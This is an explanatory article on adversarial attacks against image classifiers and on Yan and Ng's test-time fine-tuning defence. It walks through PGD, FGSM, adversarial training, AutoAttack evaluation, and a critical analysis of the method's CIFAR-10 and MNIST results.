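# Fine-tuning a classifier at test time to defend it against white-box adversarial attacks

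## Adversarial attacks, adversarial training and robust accuracy

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Someone who knows the network's weights can usually make it misclassify an image by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Adversarial training is one of the few defences that have held up against later, stronger attacks. The developer attacks the network throughout its training and trains it to classify the altered images correctly. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, early adversarially trained classifiers still misclassify about half of the images that a strong attack has altered.

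The weights of such a classifier stay fixed after training, and an attacker can take time to study them. In *Adaptive Modeling Against Adversarial Attacks*, Yan and Ng (2021) proposed fine-tuning the classifier separately for each input image before classifying it, using a small amount of the original training data from two candidate classes. They called this "post-training" and reported that it raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 46.8% to 64.5%. Such accuracy figures depend heavily on the attack used.

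### Attacks within a fixed bound

A classifier computes a score $g_k(x)$ for each class $k$ and answers with the class that scores highest. Take an image $x$ that it correctly assigns to class $c$. In the definition that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use, a second valid image $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

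$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad \text{and} \quad d(x,z) \leq \epsilon .$$

The distance $d$ is usually the $\ell_\infty$ distance, the largest change to any single colour value in the image. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the standard bound $\epsilon$ on CIFAR-10 is 8. Researchers write this as 8/255 because they rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker may change every value by up to 8 in either direction.

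A white-box attacker knows the architecture and the weights and, if there is a defence, how it works. That knowledge gives access to the gradient of the loss. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the correct label, and its gradient with respect to the image shows, for every colour value, whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves each value by the full bound in the harmful direction, in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as

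$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the correct label, $\alpha$ for the step size, and $\Pi$ for the operation that clips the result back to the allowed bound.

Suppose one colour value starts at 100, and the attacker uses a bound of 8 and a step of 3, as Yan and Ng do on CIFAR-10. The value must stay between 92 and 108. If the gradient is positive, raising the value increases the loss, so the first step takes it to 103. The attacker runs the altered image through the network again, finds the gradient still positive, and moves the value to 106. A third step would give 109, so the attacker clips the value to 108. It stays there as long as the gradient remains positive. If changes elsewhere in the image turn the gradient negative, the next step lowers the value to 105. The attacker updates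 all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image this way at the same time, and Yan and Ng's attack takes 20 steps.

Gradient ascent can end at a local maximum of the loss, so attackers often run it several times, each from a random point within the bound. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and the team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would reach a much higher loss than PGD does.

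### Adversarial training and the two kinds of base model

Mądry and colleagues state the aim of adversarial training as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner problem is the attacker's task of finding, with the weights fixed, the perturbation $\delta$ that maximizes the loss on one image. The outer problem is to adjust the weights so that this worst-case loss is small on average over the data distribution $D$. In practice, the developer runs PGD on each image in a training batch and updates the weights on the altered images. Danskin's theorem justifies this update for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds the maximum only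 approximately, so the case for the method is largely empirical and rests on the steady fall of the adversarial loss during training.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps of size 2 from a random start, under a bound of 8. They also made their network ten times wider than the usual version, because a robust classifier has to give the same answer for every allowed change to an image, which takes a more complicated boundary between classes. The wide network classified 87.3% of test images correctly when they were clean and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 8 points, and the attack lowered accuracy by another 41.5. A further defence might recover some of those 41.5 points, which represent images the network classifies correctly until someone alters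 them. The figures date from 2017, and later adversarially trained networks do considerably better.

This kind of training is slow because each weight update needs several extra passes through the network. Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, estimate that it takes 8 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. When Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) ran Mądry and colleagues' code on a single graphics card for *Fast is better than free*, training took almost 83 hours.

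Wong and colleagues' method, which Yan and Ng call Fast-FGSM, replaces the seven steps with one. It first shifts each colour value by a random amount within the bound, then takes a step of 10 and clips the result to the bound. For example, if a value of 100 is first shifted to 97, an upward step takes it to 107. If it is first shifted to 101, the step takes it to 111 and clipping brings it back to 108. With a smaller network and about 12 minutes of training, Wong and colleagues reached 83.81% accuracy on clean images and 46.06% under a PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

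The random start is essential. When Wong and colleagues left it out, robust accuracy against PGD was 0.00%. They attribute this to training examples that change each value by either the full bound or nothing, so the network is never trained on intermediate changes. They named the sudden collapse "catastrophic overfitting" and also observed it with a step of 16, even with the random start. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that under a bound of 16, single-step training with a random start gives 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for training with ten PGD steps. The two approaches give similar results under the smaller bound of 8, which Yan and Ng use.

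Yan and Ng used existing Fast-FGSM and PGD-trained networks as base models, the fixed-weight classifiers from which their fine-tuning starts. Under their own 20-step PGD attack without restarts, the Fast-FGSM model had a robust accuracy of 46.81% and the PGD-trained model 47.40%, although the running text of their paper gives 47.8% for the PGD-trained model.

### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

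Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right after a stated attack. It is used to estimate the share that the classifier would get right under every allowed perturbation. An attack searches for a perturbation that causes an error, but it can miss one that exists, so the measured figure is always equal to or higher than the true one. A weak attack can therefore make a classifier look more robust than it is. With the same weights each time, the 2017 network had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

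Researchers can compute the true robust accuracy of very small networks. Wong and colleagues did this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using mixed-integer linear programming to determine whether any allowed perturbation would succeed. One network that scored 97.66% under PGD had a true robust accuracy of 96.7%. The computation was already too large at a wider perturbation bound on MNIST, and on bigger datasets they had to rely on attacks to estimate robust accuracy.

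A gap of one point is harmless, but the gap can be far larger. Croce and Hein trace many failures of plain PGD to its fixed step size and its usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a classifier gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. A developer can cause this by accident, because multiplying all the scores by a large constant raises the classifier's confidence without changing its answers. Pang and colleagues' defence had a published robust accuracy of 31.4%, but Croce and Hein measured 89.48% with an improved PGD attack on cross-entropy and 0.00% with the same attack on a different loss.

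AutoAttack is a set of four attacks that need no manual tuning. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which starts with a step size of twice the perturbation bound and halves it when progress stalls, resuming from the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy loss. The other targets each of nine wrong classes in turn and uses a loss built from ratios of score differences, so rescaling the scores doesn't affect it. FAB searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted class. Square Attack tries random changes without using gradients and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries. An image counts as correctly classified only if the classifier still labels it correctly under all four attacks.

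Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded 10 points. The two kinds of base model came through well:

| Base model | Clean images | PGD, as its developers measured it | PGD, Yan and Ng | AutoAttack, Croce and Hein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.3% | 45.8% | 47.40% | 44.04% |
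| Fast-FGSM (Wong and colleagues) | 83.81% | 46.06% | 46.81% | 43.21% |

The columns do not describe identical copies of the networks. Those that Croce and Hein attacked, for instance, scored 87.14% and 83.34% on clean images. Still, plain PGD seems to overstate the robustness of these base models by only about three points, so Yan and Ng's starting figures were roughly right. That is little evidence of how accurate the figures are after fine-tuning, because standard AutoAttack is designed for classifiers that give the same answer every time. For classifiers with a random component, Croce and Hein had to average 20 gradient computations at each step and leave FAB out. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, and it remains in use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark and applies it to 1,024 validation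 images.

All the white-box attacks above compute the perturbation on the model under test. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes it on one model and submits the altered image to another. The second model may be an unrelated network, a separately trained copy, or a later version of the same network with different weights. Transfer attacks are generally weaker than direct ones, as Mądry and colleagues found with a separately trained copy of their own network, so a high score against them is weaker evidence of robustness.

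### The gap between training and test images

Adversarially trained networks classify attacked images much more accurately when the images come from their training set than when they are new. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 that classified almost all the training images correctly, even under attack. Its robust accuracy on test images was 47%, about 50 points lower. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so most of the failure to generalise was in robustness.

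Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD and measured its error on attacked test images throughout training. The error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting and found it on three other image collections as well. It differs from catastrophic overfitting, which a PGD attack on the training images would reveal. Robust overfitting also occurs in single-step training, though a short schedule like that of Wong and colleagues can finish before it begins.

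The best general remedy for overfitting that Rice and colleagues found was to stop training when accuracy on held-out attacked images peaks. Jeddi and colleagues also blame the learning rate. They briefly fine-tune a normally trained network on adversarial examples, with a learning rate that rises slowly and then falls fast, and report less overfitting with a fraction of the computation.

The gap may mean that the training data hold information that a finished classifier fails to use. Rice and colleagues' result suggests this is true of at least some classifiers, since the same images gave 56.8% or 48.6% robust accuracy depending on when training stopped. Schmidt and colleagues offer a less hopeful explanation, that the dataset is too small. They analysed an artificial problem with two overlapping clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, where one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier,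 but a robust one needs a number of examples that grows roughly as $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, whatever the learning algorithm. Rice and colleagues also found some support for this view. When they added 500,000 images with machine-made labels, the lowest robust error of a smaller network fell from 46.7% to 40.2%.

If a shortage of data is the only problem, reusing the same training images at test time cannot fix it. Yan and Ng hypothesize that choosing between two classes is easier than choosing among ten, and that the existing images may be enough for the two-class task.

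## How an attacked input can narrow the answer to two classes

The defender has to pick the two classes for fine-tuning without knowing the correct label. Yan and Ng use the base model's prediction as one class and find the other by attacking the submitted image a second time.

### The neighbour class

The defender receives an image $x'$, which may or may not carry an attacker's perturbation, and sees neither the clean image $x$ nor the correct label $y$. Write $f(x')$ for the label that the base model gives to $x'$. This label is the first predicted class, $y'$. The defender then treats $y'$ as if it were correct and runs an untargeted PGD attack on $x'$, which means an attack that aims at no particular wrong class. The label of the resulting image is the neighbour class, $y''$:

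$$y' = f(x'), \qquad \delta' = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, x'+\delta, y'), \qquad y'' = f(x'+\delta').$$

On CIFAR-10, the defender approximates this maximum with the same PGD settings as Yan and Ng's attacker, taking 20 steps of 3/255 within a bound of 8/255. The search starts with $\delta'$ at zero, and every step raises the loss for $y'$. After the last step, the defender clips $x'+\delta'$ to the valid range of colour values and records its label as $y''$.

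If $y''$ equals $y'$, there is no second candidate, so the defender skips the fine-tuning and keeps the base model's answer. The search is deterministic, so an attacker who knows the weights can run it too and learn which pair a given image will produce.

### Why the correct label should be one of the two

Yan and Ng argue that $y$ is very likely either $y'$ or $y''$. They consider three cases: no attack, a failed attack and a successful attack.

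The paper argues that if nobody has attacked the image, the first predicted class is already correct, but acknowledges that this holds only for images the base model classifies correctly. The Fast-FGSM model misclassifies 16.2% of clean test images. For those, the two classes include the correct label only if the second attack happens to change the prediction to it.

A failed attack leaves the correct label in place, so $y' = y$ by definition and the pair cannot miss.

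When an attack succeeds, $y'$ is wrong, so the two classes include the correct class $y$ only if $y$ is the neighbour class. The attacker has changed each colour value by at most 8, so the clean image lies within 8 of $x'$ in every value, inside the region that the defender searches. If the base model classifies the clean image correctly, that region contains at least one image that the model labels $y$. This argument requires the defender's bound to be at least as large as the attacker's. If an attacker changed some values by 10, the clean image would lie outside the region.

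Even a perfect reversal of the attack doesn't always recover the correct label. *On the reversibility of adversarial attacks* (Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2022) measures how accurately one can retrieve either the original prediction or the true class from an adversarial example. The two differ whenever the classifier was wrong about the clean image, because undoing the attack then only restores that mistake.

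When the correct class is within reach, the search still has to end there, and an untargeted attack is free to leave $y'$ for any other class. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient that it follows is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \neq y'} p_k \left(\nabla_x g_k - \nabla_x g_{y'}\right),$$

where $g_k$ is the score of class $k$ and $p_k$ the probability that the classifier currently gives it. Each rival class pulls the image towards itself with a weight equal to its probability, so the runner-up has the most influence. If the attacker has pushed a cat just far enough to make it a "dog", "cat" is probably the runner-up, and the second attack will tend to go back to it.

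Adversarial training may also help. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* that it flattens the loss around each image for the correct class but not for the wrong classes. A small change to the image should therefore overturn a wrong label more easily than a right one.

Classifiers also tend to confuse pairs of classes in both directions. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) attacked 19 CIFAR-10 classifiers trained for robustness and averaged their errors. Most errors fell within a few pairs, such as cat and dog, car and truck, or plane and ship, and the table of errors was largely symmetric. If attacks mostly turn cats into dogs and dogs into cats, attacking the label "dog" is a reasonable way to find "cat".

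### When three classes meet

Schwinn and colleagues also found that their classifiers often mistook attacked images of deer for either frogs or birds. A simplified example with these three classes shows how the second attack can miss.

Suppose that only two colour values matter and that both are 100 in a clean photograph of a deer. Let $u$ and $v$ be the increases in the two values, and let the scores be

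$$g_{\text{deer}} = 0, \qquad g_{\text{frog}} = -2 + 0.5u + 0.1v, \qquad g_{\text{bird}} = -2 + 0.1u + 0.4v.$$

The clean image has $u = v = 0$, so "deer" has the highest score, 0 against −2. Raising either value raises the scores of both wrong classes, so the attacker raises both values to 108. The scores are then 2.8 for "frog", 2.0 for "bird" and 0 for "deer", and the first predicted class is "frog".

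The defender may now move each value between 100 and 116, and the clean image sits at one corner of that region. But "bird" is about seven times as probable as "deer" at the starting point, so the gradient points mainly towards "bird". The first step lowers one value to 105 and raises the other to 111, which changes the label to "bird". The search ends with the values at 100 and 116, where "bird" scores 4.4. The two candidates are then "frog" and "bird", neither of which is correct. Without the bird class, the same search would have lowered both values and reached the clean image.

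| Image | First value | Second value | Deer | Frog | Bird | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100 | 100 | 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | Deer |
| After the attacker's PGD | 108 | 108 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | Frog |
| After the defender's PGD | 100 | 116 | 0 | −0.4 | 4.4 | Bird |

Yan and Ng also tried a targeted search, which attacks $x'$ nine times, once toward each of the other classes, and picks the class that reaches the highest confidence. This search would still misclassify the deer image. The attack aimed at "deer" would return to the clean image, where the classifier gives "deer" a probability of 79%, but the attack aimed at "bird" would reach 98%.

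Yan and Ng recognise the problem and suggest that a random input is less likely to lie where three classes meet than where two do, though they add that this depends on the classifier. But an attacked image isn't random, because the attacker has moved it in whatever direction most reduces the probability of the correct class. That may well be towards a region where several wrong classes score highly.

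### The hit rate and the ceiling it sets

Yan and Ng attacked every image in the CIFAR-10 test set, then ran the defender's search on each attacked image to measure how often the pair contains the correct label. It did for 87.07% of the images with the untargeted search and 87.83% with the targeted search, which runs nine times as many attacks.

The Fast-FGSM base model correctly labels 46.81% of the attacked images. The neighbour class must therefore supply the other 40.3 points, and so is correct for about three quarters of the images that the base model gets wrong. A second candidate drawn at random from the other nine classes would add only about 6 points, for a hit rate near 53%, so the second attack carries information about the correct label. A simpler way to get a second candidate would be to take the runner-up in the base model's scores for $x'$, which needs no extra computation,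 but Yan and Ng do not report how often that would be correct.

A defender who always chose correctly between the two candidates would reach 87% robust accuracy. Yan and Ng's best result after fine-tuning is 64.5%, a gain of 17.7 points out of a possible 40.3. Most of the remaining errors come from choosing the wrong candidate, and only 13 points come from pairs that leave out the correct label.

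This ceiling is slightly higher than the Fast-FGSM model's 83.80% accuracy on clean images, so for at least 3.3% of the test images, the pair contained the correct label even though the base model misclassifies the clean image. The argument about the clean image lying within the search region does not cover those cases. They are possible because the defender searches around $x'$ and can reach images that the attacker could not, up to 16 away from the clean image in each colour value.

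### Independent evidence

Wu and colleagues ran almost the same test on a different network. They used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked versions of an image. Starting from the 8,492 test images that the network classified correctly when clean, they attacked each one with PGD and then attacked whatever label came out. The outcomes were:

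| Outcome of the second attack | First label correct (5,584 images) | First label wrong (2,908 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Label stays the same | 3,033 | 19 |
| Label changes to the correct class | not possible | 1,928 |
| Label changes to a wrong class | 2,551 | 961 |

The neighbour class was correct for 66% of the images that the first attack had flipped. In another 33%, the second attack led to a third class, as in the deer example, so this failure is common after a successful attack, at least on this network. If the neighbour class were correct for 66% of the Fast-FGSM model's errors, the hit rate would be about 82%, five points below Yan and Ng's 87%. Wu and colleagues also left out images that the network misclassified when clean, which are probably harder to recover. The difference may reflect the different networks and attack settings, but it is a reason not to treat 87% as a general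 figure.

By their counts, the second attack overturned 99% of the wrong labels but only 46% of the right ones. The label stayed the same for 3,052 images and was correct for all but 19 of them, so Yan and Ng's rule of keeping the base model's answer when no neighbour appears looks safe. Among the 5,440 images whose label changed, the first label was correct for 47%, the neighbour class for 35% and neither for 18%. When the label changes, the defender therefore needs another way to choose between the two candidates. Wu and colleagues also used the fact that wrong labels are easier to overturn, in a defence that alters the input and leaves the weights unchanged.

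Research on conformal prediction offers a less direct check. This technique returns a set of classes for each image instead of a single answer, and uses held-out images to calibrate the size of the sets so that they contain the correct class at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) applied it to adversarially trained networks, using the same attack on the calibration and test images. On CIFAR-10, under a 100-step PGD attack, the sets averaged 3.10 classes and contained the correct one 90.55% of the time. On clean images, they averaged 1.62 classes and contained the correct one 97.42% of the time.

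An average set size above three suggests that the two most probable classes would exclude the correct one in more than a tenth of cases, which is consistent with Yan and Ng's 13%. The comparison is loose because set size varies between images and the sets follow the network's own ranking, without a second attack.

Narrowing the answer to two classes requires a robust base model. In Liu and colleagues' results, the prediction sets for networks without adversarial training grew under attack until they held nearly all the classes. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) likewise reports much smaller sets for adversarially trained networks. But a more robust base model does not always produce smaller sets. Under the 100-step attack, TRADES had higher accuracy than standard adversarial training (53.07% against 50.17%) but slightly larger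 sets, averaging 3.31 classes. The number of classes in the dataset has a much larger effect. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, standard adversarial training needed an average of 23.79 classes per set for about 90% coverage, so a pair would probably miss the correct label much more often than on CIFAR-10.

The hit rate also depends on the first attack. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) found that some attacks only swap the classifier's top two labels, while PGD pushes the original label further down the ranking. This difference may explain why Liu and colleagues needed fewer classes under AutoAttack (an average of 2.54 for 93.25% coverage) than under PGD, even though AutoAttack caused more errors. Wu and colleagues point out that two of AutoAttack's components, FAB and Square Attack, tend to stop near the boundary between classes, where the correct class is likely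 to be a close second.

Yan and Ng's attacker tries only to make the first answer wrong. An attacker who knew about the pair could try to keep the correct class out of it. Adversarial training offers some protection, since *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that such training also makes it harder to push the correct class out of the top few. Evidence from attacks that try to make the classifier uncertain is mixed. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes one that produces much larger prediction sets than ordinary attacks, although it does not always cause the most errors. Liu and colleagues tried a simpler version on CIFAR-100 that spreads the probability as evenly as possible over the classes. With standard adversarial training, the average set barely changed, from 23.79 classes to 23.82. Neither attack specifically tries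 to keep the correct class out of Yan and Ng's pair, so the 87% hit rate still applies only to an attacker who ignores the second search.

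## Fine-tuning on the two candidate classes

To choose between the two candidate classes, Yan and Ng briefly retrain the base model on images of those classes. They considered two alternatives. The defender cannot train on the submitted image itself, because its correct label is unknown. Training further on the whole dataset would make the final weights harder for an attacker to predict, but would not tailor the network to the submitted image.

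### The procedure

For each submitted image $x'$, the defender takes these steps:

1. Find the first predicted class $y'$ and the neighbour class $y''$. If they are the same, return the base model's answer and stop.
2. Draw 128 images of class $y'$ and 128 images of class $y''$ at random from the original training set.
3. Perturb these images and update the weights so that the network classifies the perturbed images correctly. Continue for 50 epochs, or passes through the images.
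4. Classify $x'$ with the updated weights.
5. Discard those weights and return to the base model for the next image.

The number 128 is the batch size used to train the base model, so it would differ for another base model. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so each round of fine-tuning uses a small fraction of the data and needs no new images. The updates use stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a momentum of 0.9, which means that each update carries over nine tenths of the previous one.

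The paper is unclear about how many updates fine-tuning takes. Its pseudocode draws the images once and updates the weights after each image, which would make 12,800 updates over 50 epochs. The description of the experiments refers to a mixed batch of 256 images, which suggests one update per epoch and 50 in total. Yan and Ng's published code should settle the question.

Fine-tuning trains the network on only the two candidate classes, but it keeps all ten outputs, so it can still predict one of the other eight.

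### Two ways to perturb the training images

The ordinary variant is adversarial training on two classes instead of ten. Write $u$ for a training image, and $D_{y'}$ and $D_{y''}$ for the training images of the two classes. The defender then solves

$$\min_\theta \left( \mathbb{E}_{u \sim D_{y'}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, u+\delta, y')\right] + \mathbb{E}_{u \sim D_{y''}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, u+\delta, y'')\right] \right).$$

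The defender computes a separate perturbation for each training image and recomputes it as the weights change. Yan and Ng recommend using the same kind of adversarial training that produced the base model, which means single-step training for a Fast-FGSM model and PGD for a PGD-trained one.

Recomputing these perturbations is slow, so they also propose a "fixed" variant. The defender already has one perturbation, the change that the second attack made to the submitted image, and adds it to every training image:

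$$\delta_{\text{fix}} = x'' - x', \qquad \min_\theta \left( \mathbb{E}_{u \sim D_{y'}}\left[L(\theta, u+\delta_{\text{fix}}, y')\right] + \mathbb{E}_{u \sim D_{y''}}\left[L(\theta, u+\delta_{\text{fix}}, y'')\right] \right).$$

Here $x''$ is the image at the end of the second attack. If that attack lowered a colour value from 108 to 100, the fixed perturbation at that position is −8. A training image from either class with a value of 150 at that position would have it changed to 142. The network only has to resist this one pattern, which is easier to achieve with few images.

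It is less obvious that resisting the pattern leads to the correct answer. Consider a linear classifier that computes $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and answers $y''$ when $s$ is positive and $y'$ otherwise. Suppose the attacker succeeded and the second attack exactly reversed the damage, so $x''$ is the clean image and $y''$ the correct class. Let $s(x'') = 2$, and let the second attack's perturbation add $w \cdot \delta_{\text{fix}} = 3$ to the score. The submitted image then has a score of $2 - 3 = -1$, so the classifier wrongly answers $y'$.

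During fine-tuning, the perturbation raises the score of every training image by 3, which pushes images of class $y'$ towards $y''$. Training can compensate by making the weights less sensitive to the pattern. If the perturbation then added only 1 and the clean score stayed at 2, the submitted image would score 1 and get the correct label. But training can also lower $b$ by 3, which would give the submitted image a score of −4 and make the wrong label harder to overturn. Both solutions fit the training images because the images all carry the same perturbation.

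Ordinary adversarial training avoids this ambiguity. It raises the scores of images from class $y'$ and lowers the scores of images from class $y''$, so a change in $b$ that helps one class hurts the other. A deep network is more complicated than this example, and Yan and Ng do not measure the two effects separately.

A different weakness of the ordinary variant is that it adapts very little to the individual image. The submitted image affects the objective only through the choice of the pair, and ten classes make only 45 pairs. Two images that both lead to "cat" and "dog" therefore get the same fine-tuning, apart from the random choice of training images and any random starts. A defender could prepare 45 specialised networks in advance and look up the right one. In the fixed variant, the objective also depends on the image through $\delta_{\text{fix}}$.

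### Results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

Yan and Ng tested both variants on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They attacked the base model and gave the same altered images to the network before and after fine-tuning. For MNIST, they used a 40-step PGD attack with a bound of 0.3 and a step size of 0.01, for pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Base model | Fine-tuning | Accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy on clean images |
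|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fast-FGSM | None | 46.81% | 83.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fast-FGSM | Ordinary, single-step | 61.27% | 82.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fast-FGSM | Fixed | 64.48% | 85.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-trained | None | 47.40% | 87.29% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-trained | Ordinary, single-step | 54.90% | 87.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-trained | Fixed | 53.17% | 85.77% |
| MNIST | Fast-FGSM | None | 92.04% | 98.50% |
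| MNIST | Fast-FGSM | Ordinary, single-step | 94.13% | 98.47% |
| MNIST | Fast-FGSM | Fixed | 94.41% | 98.46% |
| MNIST | PGD-trained | None | 95.36% | 99.03% |
| MNIST | PGD-trained | Ordinary, single-step | 94.30% | 99.13% |
| MNIST | PGD-trained | Fixed | 94.33% | 99.19% |
| MNIST | PGD-trained | Ordinary, PGD | 96.18% | 98.74% |

The fixed variant achieved the main result, raising the Fast-FGSM model's robust accuracy by 17.7 points to 64.5%. The PGD-trained model started from almost the same robust accuracy but gained at most 7.5 points, or 7.1 if the 47.8% in the paper's running text is the right starting figure. Its best result came from the ordinary variant, so neither way of perturbing the images is better for both models.

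The PGD-trained model might have done better on CIFAR-10 with PGD fine-tuning. Yan and Ng advise matching the fine-tuning to the base model's training, but they do not report PGD fine-tuning on that dataset. On MNIST, PGD fine-tuning raised the PGD-trained model's robust accuracy by 0.8 points compared with no fine-tuning at test time, while the two variants that need less compute lowered it by about one point.

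The gains on MNIST look small mainly because the base models were already accurate. On the Fast-FGSM model, the fixed variant removed about 30% of the errors on attacked digits, close to the third it removed on CIFAR-10.

Clean accuracy matters because a deployed classifier sees many images that nobody has attacked, and the defender fine-tunes for those too. The changes in clean accuracy were modest. On CIFAR-10, they ranged from a loss of 1.5 points for the PGD-trained model to a gain of 1.8 points for the Fast-FGSM model, both with the fixed variant. The gain is plausible because the base model misclassifies 16% of clean images, and fine-tuning can correct some of those errors.

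The paper reports one figure for each setting and doesn't report how much it varies between random draws of training images. If the CIFAR-10 results cover all 10,000 test images, sampling error is about half a percentage point, much too small to explain the gains there. The PGD-trained model's improvement on MNIST is 82 images, so a repeat run would be more informative for MNIST than for CIFAR-10.

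### How much of the gain comes from the neighbour class

Any fine-tuning changes the weights, and that alone could disrupt an attack designed for the old ones. Yan and Ng tested whether the choice of classes matters by fine-tuning the Fast-FGSM model on CIFAR-10 with three mixtures of 256 images.

| Images for fine-tuning | Robust accuracy | Gain over base model |
|---|---|---|
| Half from the first predicted class, half from a random other class | 51.98% | 5.2 points |
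| Random images from the whole training set | 57.90% | 11.1 points |
| Half from the first predicted class, half from the neighbour class | 64.48% | 17.7 points |

They conclude that changing the model and simplifying the task both help, but about 11 of the 17.7 points come from fine-tuning on random training images, with no second attack and no pair of candidates. Replacing those images with images from the two candidate classes adds 6.6 points.

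Even 6.6 points may be too high, because the paper labels the 64.48% result inconsistently. The ablation lists it as single-step fine-tuning, like the other two rows, but the main results list it as the fixed variant and give 61.27% for single-step fine-tuning. If the main results are labelled correctly, the ablation compares two different training methods, and the neighbour class's advantage with the same method is 3.4 points.

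Choosing the second class at random gives a result almost 6 points below that for random training images, so a pair that lacks the correct class seems to be worse than no pair at all. This is expected when the first prediction is wrong, because half of the images then reinforce the wrong label and the other half usually contains no images of the correct class. The same presumably happens to the 13% of attacked images for which the neighbour search misses the correct class.

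A pair with a random second class contains the correct label only about 53% of the time, yet the network reached 51.98% accuracy. If it had answered only with classes from the pair, it would have had to choose correctly almost every time the correct label was present. More likely, some images went back to their correct class even though that class was not in the fine-tuning data, simply because the weights had changed.

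A perfect choice between the two candidate classes would recover 40.3 points. The full gain of 17.7 points is 44% of that. Only part of the gain depends on the neighbour class, either 6.6 points or 3.4, which is 16% or 8% of the 40.3.

These are net figures, since fine-tuning can also make correct answers wrong, and Yan and Ng do not report recoveries and losses separately. If fine-tuning made no correct answers wrong, it recovered 44% of the recoverable images. If it made a tenth of the base model's correct answers wrong, it lost 4.7 percentage points and must have recovered about 56% of the recoverable images to reach 64.48% accuracy.

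### Whether two classes are easier to separate robustly than ten

Yan and Ng do not separately test their premise that two classes are easier than ten.

In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) compared adversarially trained networks with two to ten labels. They chose one CIFAR-10 class as the target and varied the number of labels by merging some or all of the other nine classes into one called "other". All the networks saw the same images. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it moved an image into or out of the target class, because counting every error would have favored the two-label network, which had fewer ways to be wrong.

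Over 20 random orderings of the classes, robust accuracy fell as the number of labels rose. Reducing the number of labels from ten to six made little difference, but networks with four or two labels were clearly more robust. When Qian and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary training and clean images, accuracy rose slightly with the number of labels, so the advantage of fewer labels is specific to robustness.

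This supports the premise, but the experiment doesn't match post-training exactly. The attacks were bounded in $\ell_2$ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker could concentrate the change in a few places. The two-label networks also learned from images of all ten classes under coarser labels, whereas post-training uses images of only two classes.

The choice of classes also matters, because the neighbour search tends to pick classes that the base model confuses, while an average over random target classes includes easy distinctions. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) reports robust accuracy separately for each CIFAR-10 class. Under PGD, an adversarially trained network classified 52.1% of all test images correctly, but only 25.3% of cats and 38.6% of dogs, compared with 71.6%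 of automobiles. A network separating cats from trucks would probably be very robust, but the second attack will seldom produce that pair.

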